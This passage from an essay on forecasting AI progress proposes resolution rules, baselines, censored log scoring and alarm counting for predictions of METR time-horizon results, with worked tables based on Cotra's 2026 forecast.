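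OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A curve through that point and the 12-minute 80% horizon has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, which is 11 times longer. On METR's tasks the ratio is four to six. Tasks that fail regardless of length would flatten the curve this way, but so would other kinds of unreliability. Even allowing for this, the benchmark horizon is roughly ten times the one inside the company.

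Naam's claim about the pace is weaker. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. This implies that the 50% horizon for real work doubled every 2.7 to 4 months, depending on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, which is about as fast as METR's. Naam instead measures growth at 80% success from June to October and finds it far slower than the forecasts. Both findings can be true if agents are learning to do longer tasks faster than they are becoming reliable. The company data may also be skewed, since staff choose which tasks to hand over and may choose harder ones as they come to trust the agents.

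Epoch AI separately tested six models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. That supports Naam on the level, but a single comparison can't be used to measure the pace.

Forecasters should ask two questions about each milestone, one about the benchmark and one about real work, such as the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents complete. The second question should specify the kind of work, because the agents' success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. The drawback of this measure is that OpenAI decides what to publish about its own agents.

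### The resolution rule

Nobody has yet run a full verification scheme for AI forecasts. The scheme proposed here draws on the El Niño outlook and on past problems in AI forecasting. Its first step is to write down, before anyone makes a forecast, how the outcome will be decided.

The rule specifies the test version, the success rate, the method of fitting the curve and a reference model. A forecast would then give the number of doublings between the leading model's time horizon and that of a reference such as Claude Opus 4.5, with both measured on the same tasks. An error that scales all the human times by the same factor cancels out, much as subtracting the tropical average removes general warming from the relative El Niño index. The gap between two models can still change when the test suite changes. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the original suite and 1.5 times on the new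 one, a change of half a doubling. When METR replaces a suite, it should keep running the old one until all forecasts made on it have resolved, as far as the old tasks allow.

The verification rule also needs precise dates, because METR publishes its results weeks after a model comes out. A workable rule would count every model released by 31 December and measured by the end of February. Since METR skips some models, the rule also has to say that unmeasured models don't count. Forecasters would then partly be predicting which models METR measures in time, but this is better than disputing the outcome afterwards.

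Forecasts should be about the estimate METR publishes, not the model's true ability, because nobody ever observes a model's true ability. This makes forecasts wider, since they must also cover measurement error. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a measurement error of roughly 0.9 doublings. If the spread of 0.84 doublings in Cotra's January forecast covered only her uncertainty about AI itself, adding the measurement error would raise it to about 1.25 doublings.

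### Full distributions, on fixed dates, in an archive

Forecasters would publish on a fixed day each quarter, so that nobody can wait for a convenient moment. Each forecast would cover the ends of the next eight quarters and give at least seven percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. The outer percentiles matter because the tails determine most of the score when a large jump occurs.

An archive would keep every forecast with its date, including those from people who later drop out. Keeping only the forecasts of people who stayed would make the record look better than it was, because people tend to leave after bad results. The archive would also store the data and baseline as they stood when each forecast was made. Since METR's correction in March, anyone who rebuilds a January baseline from today's data will get numbers that no forecaster could have seen in January.

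### One forecast, several baselines

Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 shows how much the baseline matters. The leading model in January was Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, with a horizon of 4.8 hours. Extrapolating thirteen months from its release gives about 17 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months and about 46 hours if it doubles every four.

A baseline also needs a spread to get a probability score. Here each baseline is a bell curve in doublings with a standard deviation of 1. That value is invented, and a real one should come from the trend's own past errors. Cotra's forecast has a median of 24 hours and a spread of 0.84. The table gives the log gain of her forecast over each baseline, and over a third that weights the two trends equally, for several possible outcomes.

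| Record at the end of 2026 | Gain over seven-month trend | Gain over four-month trend | Gain over the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | −0.06 | +1.09 | +0.36 |
| 24 hours | +0.30 | +0.61 | +0.44 |
| 40 hours | +0.55 | −0.19 | +0.11 |
| 100 hours | +0.44 | −2.20 | −1.58 |
| "At least 16 hours" | +0.35 | −0.21 | +0.03 |

If the record is 40 hours, about what the November update suggests, her forecast is skilful against the slower, seven-month baseline, since she gave that outcome 1.7 times as much probability. It is unskilful against the faster, four-month baseline, since she gave the outcome only 0.83 times as much.

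An analyst could make Cotra's forecast look better still by using METR's January revision as the baseline. The revision put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which projects to more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Against that baseline, a 40-hour record gives Cotra a gain of about 0.8. But METR published the figure two weeks after she made her forecast, so she couldn't have used it as a baseline. Because the choice of baseline can change the score, analysts should make it before they know the result.

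An equal mixture of the two trends is the best default baseline. Forecasters in January disagreed about whether growth had sped up, and a simple baseline should reflect that uncertainty. The mixture is also harder to beat than whichever trend turns out to be wrong. Analysts should still report the gain over each trend, because a forecaster who beats only the slower one may simply have noticed the acceleration.

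### When the answer is "at least 16 hours"

Statisticians call a result censored when they know only that it lies beyond some limit. Dropping such a result would be wrong because it would leave only the periods when AI progressed slowly enough to measure, which would make people who forecast slow progress look more accurate than they were. Treating 16 hours as the exact result would also be wrong because it would penalize anyone who expected more. In the table, Cotra's forecast beats the four-month trend by 1.09 if the record is exactly 16 hours and loses to it by 0.21 if the record is at least 16 hours.

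The log score can deal with censoring directly:

$$S = \begin{cases}\ln f(x) & \text{if the result is a measured value } x \text{ below } c\\[4pt] \ln\big(1-F(c)\big) & \text{if the result is only known to be at least } c\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the limit of the test, $f$ is the forecast's probability density and $F(c)$ is the forecast probability of a result below $c$. The probability of a result above 16 hours was 76% under Cotra's forecast, 53% under the seven-month trend and 94% under the four-month trend.

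This stays a proper score as long as the limit $c$ is fixed in advance. If METR chose the limit after seeing the results, that choice could affect which forecaster scores best. The score also can't distinguish between two forecasts that give the same chance of passing 16 hours, even if one expects 20 hours and the other 200. When a newer suite can measure the model, analysts should score the forecasts again on the new estimate and publish both scores.

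Treating the result as certainly above 16 hours is an approximation, because the lower end of METR's interval for Mythos Preview was 8.5 hours. A limit below the point where measurements become unreliable would be safer, but it would censor more results.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A forecaster can have a good average score and still give no warning of jumps, and many readers want that warning. Each quarter, forecasters would therefore also state the probability that the next leading model will exceed the trend by more than the allowed error. The organisers would count any probability above a preset threshold as an alarm, then report the number of alarms followed by a jump (hits), alarms not followed by one (false alarms), and jumps with no alarm (misses). They should also score the probabilities themselves.

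Even a famous case can be hard to classify. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. The next table shows how far the horizon exceeded the trend, measured in doublings, and allows for an error of 0.58 doublings (a factor of 1.5). It also includes horizons of 8 and 20 hours, which Becker thought might have resulted if one task had been different.

| Opus 4.6's estimated horizon | Excess over seven-month trend | Excess over four-month trend |
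|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| 12 hours | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 20 hours | 1.45 | 1.24 |

At 12 hours, it was a jump relative to the slower trend only. A different result on one task could have made it a jump relative to both trends or to neither.

El Niño forecasters announce El Niño conditions quickly but confirm a full episode only later. AI forecasters could likewise record a jump as provisional at once and confirm it only when a second test shows it too, or when METR has measured the model again on a suite with enough long tasks. Waiting matters because the next model may return to the old trend, as Claude Opus 4.7 did just after Mythos Preview.

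### How many years it would take

The number of independent results needed to show that one forecaster is better than another depends on the test, even when each test has the same 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. The random-walk test counts only how often each forecaster was closer to the outcome. A test that compares the sizes of their errors needs fewer results, but it assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. This rough comparison assumes that the two forecasters' errors are unrelated.

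| A's typical error | How often A is closer | Results needed, counting wins | Results needed, comparing error sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% smaller than B's | 61% | about 160 | about 60 |
| Half of B's | 70% | about 45 | about 16 |

If AI releases provide four independent results a year, which is probably an overestimate, detecting a 30% advantage would take 15 years by comparing error sizes and about 40 by counting wins. Detecting a twofold advantage would take 4 and 11 years, respectively. With two independent results a year, all these times double.

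When two forecasters' errors are correlated, it takes less time to tell which forecaster is better, because both face the same surprises and the difference between them is easier to see. If their errors had a correlation of 0.91, as those of the two kinds of ENSO model do, the forecaster with the 30% smaller error would be closer 73% of the time. Counting wins would then require about 35 results, which would still take about nine years.

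More forecast questions help only if they add independent information. Questions about field work, revenue and computing costs would probably add more than extra benchmarks, since their answers depend on more than the latest model release.

For the first few years, readers can use the archive to identify bad forecasters but not to rank good ones. If three of the first five independent results fall outside a forecaster's 90% intervals, those intervals are almost certainly too narrow, because a calibrated forecaster would miss that many less than 1% of the time.
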